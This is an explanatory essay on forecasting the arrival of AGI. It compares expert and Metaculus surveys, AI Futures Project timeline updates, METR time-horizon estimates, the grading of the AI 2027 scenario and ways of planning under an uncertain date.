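Over eight years, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. The two columns are hard to reconcile, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, explain the gap partly by the time it takes to put machines to work. But the definition requires only that people *could* build the machines. More likely, many respondents don't have settled views and react to the wording. Researchers also give later dates when they are given a year and asked for a probability than when they are given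 a probability and asked for a year.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses to take its survey and analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. It collected the answers in December 2024, before most of today's coding agents were available.

Older surveys make the trend less clear. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, close to the 2024 result. The sample was unusual, however, because only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the most cited AI researchers, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports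 a 2019 survey in which researchers gave 2060, much as they had in 2016. The shift towards earlier dates in the AI Impacts series therefore came mostly after 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

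An expert who gave both median answers, an 80% chance of agreement and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, would put the overall chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%. The same expert would put it at 20% by 2039, since the median expert gives 25% for that date if agreement comes at all. So 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what is true. After commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* complained that the institute had presented answers to a similar question as direct forecasts, it changed the wording.

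Experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face much of the uncertainty.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI sooner. In late July 2026, their forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stronger version, which would also need to assemble a model car. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on such questions have fallen from about 50 years to about five.

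Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which AGI meant matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already existed, but 52% said reaching it would require a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small to show what researchers in general believe.

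### Dates that moved within a year

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the change was that METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long skilled people take, was growing faster than he had thought. A new model had also impressed him, so he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, though nobody can check that reduction against data yet.

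In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that there would be a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

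Lifland and colleagues' own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report, and they could not establish why. They then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The simpler methods may be more trustworthy here, because selecting among a model's simulated futures helps little if the model itself is wrong.

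In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam thinks such forecasts rely on unrealistic tests. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google. The equivalent figure for OpenAI was 16 minutes, after he adjusted for faulty tasks and tools. An extrapolation from METR's tests gives a figure 33 times higher than OpenAI's. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

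Naam finds that the real figure has been growing much more slowly than the forecasts, so the hundredfold gap between them is widening. If the real figure doubled every four months, it would make up that gap, about seven doublings, in a little over two years. His evidence counts against using the length of tasks in a test to predict when an automated researcher will arrive. It doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, because AI agents that fail at most long tasks might still speed up research by doing many short ones.

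### Vinge's symptoms, 33 years later

The later stages are the hardest to forecast. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. They agreed that AI would gradually change from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but their predictions diverged about what would happen after that. Vinge listed symptoms that should appear before a singularity, and people can already check some of them.

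Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until "true technological unemployment" arrived. Automation of this kind has begun, with AI now writing most of the code at some AI companies, but the unemployment hasn't been visible in the wider economy. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found AI had little effect on the Danish labour market up to early 2024, though this was before there were capable coding agents.

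Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster. He thought new ideas had taken decades to enter the culture when he began writing, but only about eighteen months by 1993. He admitted that this apparent change might just reflect his own declining imagination. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that measures the spread of a product rather than an idea. He also predicted that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace. Company leaders and their critics now discuss it openly, but this took about thirty years.

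Teams of people and computers are now common, as he hoped, but their results are mixed. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In another experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A team of this kind also produced the RAND report, with language models drafting most of the text and people directing and checking it.

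Vinge thought the event that set off the singularity might surprise even the researchers involved, and his forecast has done well so far. No such event has clearly happened, but researchers have been surprised along the way. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi was not surprised, and noted that people inside the companies had been warning about this.

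These successes are only weak evidence that a singularity is coming, because ordinary technical progress could produce most of the same symptoms. Suppose a symptom has a 90% chance of appearing if a singularity is on the way and a 70% chance if it isn't. Someone who thought a singularity was 50% likely should raise that estimate to only about 56% after seeing the symptom.

### Grading a detailed scenario

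*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described events month by month, so people could check it early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

Accuracy varied widely among the predictions behind the overall figure. In the scenario, the best score on a test of fixing software bugs rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether it is compared with the curve the forecasters intended or the one they published, which contained an error.

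Other people's forecasts for 2025 had a similar pattern. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a group of forecasters was about right on test scores but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

People who grade their own predictions can be too generous. Kurzweil judged in 2010 that 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct, but volunteers recruited by Armstrong later judged fewer than half of the predictions they checked to be true. Lifland and Kokotajlo were stricter in at least one respect. Averaging all their individual predictions would have given a pace of 75% in February, but they preferred to average over categories, which gave a lower figure.

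Detail makes a scenario easier to test but less likely to come true in full. The following percentages are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company automates nearly all its coding | 80% | 80% |
| This at least doubles the pace of its research | 80% | 64% |
| Shortages of chips and power don't stop the acceleration | 75% | 48% |
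| No government halts it | 75% | 36% |
| The company builds a superintelligence within two years | 70% | 25% |
| It makes a deal with a rival instead of fighting | 70% | 18% |

Each step in the story is likely, but the chance that all of them happen is less than one in five. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a simple one, because details help them imagine how it might happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off all diplomatic relations. One group estimated the probability of a break for any reason. Another group estimated the probability of a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their estimate was more than three times as high.

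Multiplying probabilities can also make a scenario look too unlikely. Two independent events that each have an 80% chance both happen 64% of the time, but if the second always follows the first, both happen 80% of the time. The scenario's ending can also be likely even when the scenario itself is not. A superintelligence might arrive through a different company, after a pause or by another technical route, and the probabilities of all those stories add up.

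### Forecasts over decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' forecasts about politics and economics fell towards chance at about five years ahead. In 2023, he and his colleagues published a rare test of longer forecasts. Experts had estimated in 1988 and 1997 how likely particular countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster for more distant dates. Both subjects change slowly, so they should be easier to forecast than a singularity.

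Technology forecasts have a mixed record. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In a later assessment by Richard Albright, expert judges found that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. This is much more encouraging for forecasts that extend hardware trends than for forecasts of a society of software minds.

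Few people have scored forecasts made decades ahead. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade, and forecasters may retire before the date arrives. Someone who makes one-year forecasts can learn from 25 rounds of results in the time it takes to check one 25-year forecast. As Sarma and colleagues point out, AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts of AGI itself to learn from.

Even short-range forecasts can go out of date quickly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months left in the year.

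### Planning without a date

Genewein and colleagues warn that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions when growth compounds. If effective computing power could grow anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold a year, rather than exactly tenfold, the highest possible result after ten years is about a million times the lowest.

Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend using forecasts to build a range of scenarios, as military planners prepare for wars that they consider unlikely. A planner can then look for choices that work tolerably in all of them. Suppose a government has three options, with these invented costs in billions of dollars:

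| | Superintelligence by 2028 | Superintelligence around 2045 | None this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Train inspectors and prepare emergency plans | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Ban all advanced AI now | 20 | 25 | 50 |

A government that was sure of the first column would choose the ban, and one that was sure of the last would wait. A government that didn't know the date could choose the inspectors, because their highest cost is 40, compared with 50 for the ban and 100 for waiting. It would still have to judge probabilities when deciding which futures belong in the table, because adding one far-fetched disaster could change the answer.

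Planners can also name in advance the signs that would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems that complete weeks-long software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They would tie each policy to its own evidence, such as security rules to what AI systems can do and help for workers to job losses.

Such signs may give little warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models quite suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. People may also disagree about how close a sign is. Suppose the sign is AI completing a project that takes a person two 40-hour weeks, and that time horizons double every four months. If the current horizon is the roughly nine hours that Naam attributes to the extrapolations, AI would get there in about 13 months. If it is his 16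 minutes, AI would take nearly three years. A government that needed 18 months to train inspectors before then would already be late on the first estimate, but could wait more than a year to start on the second.
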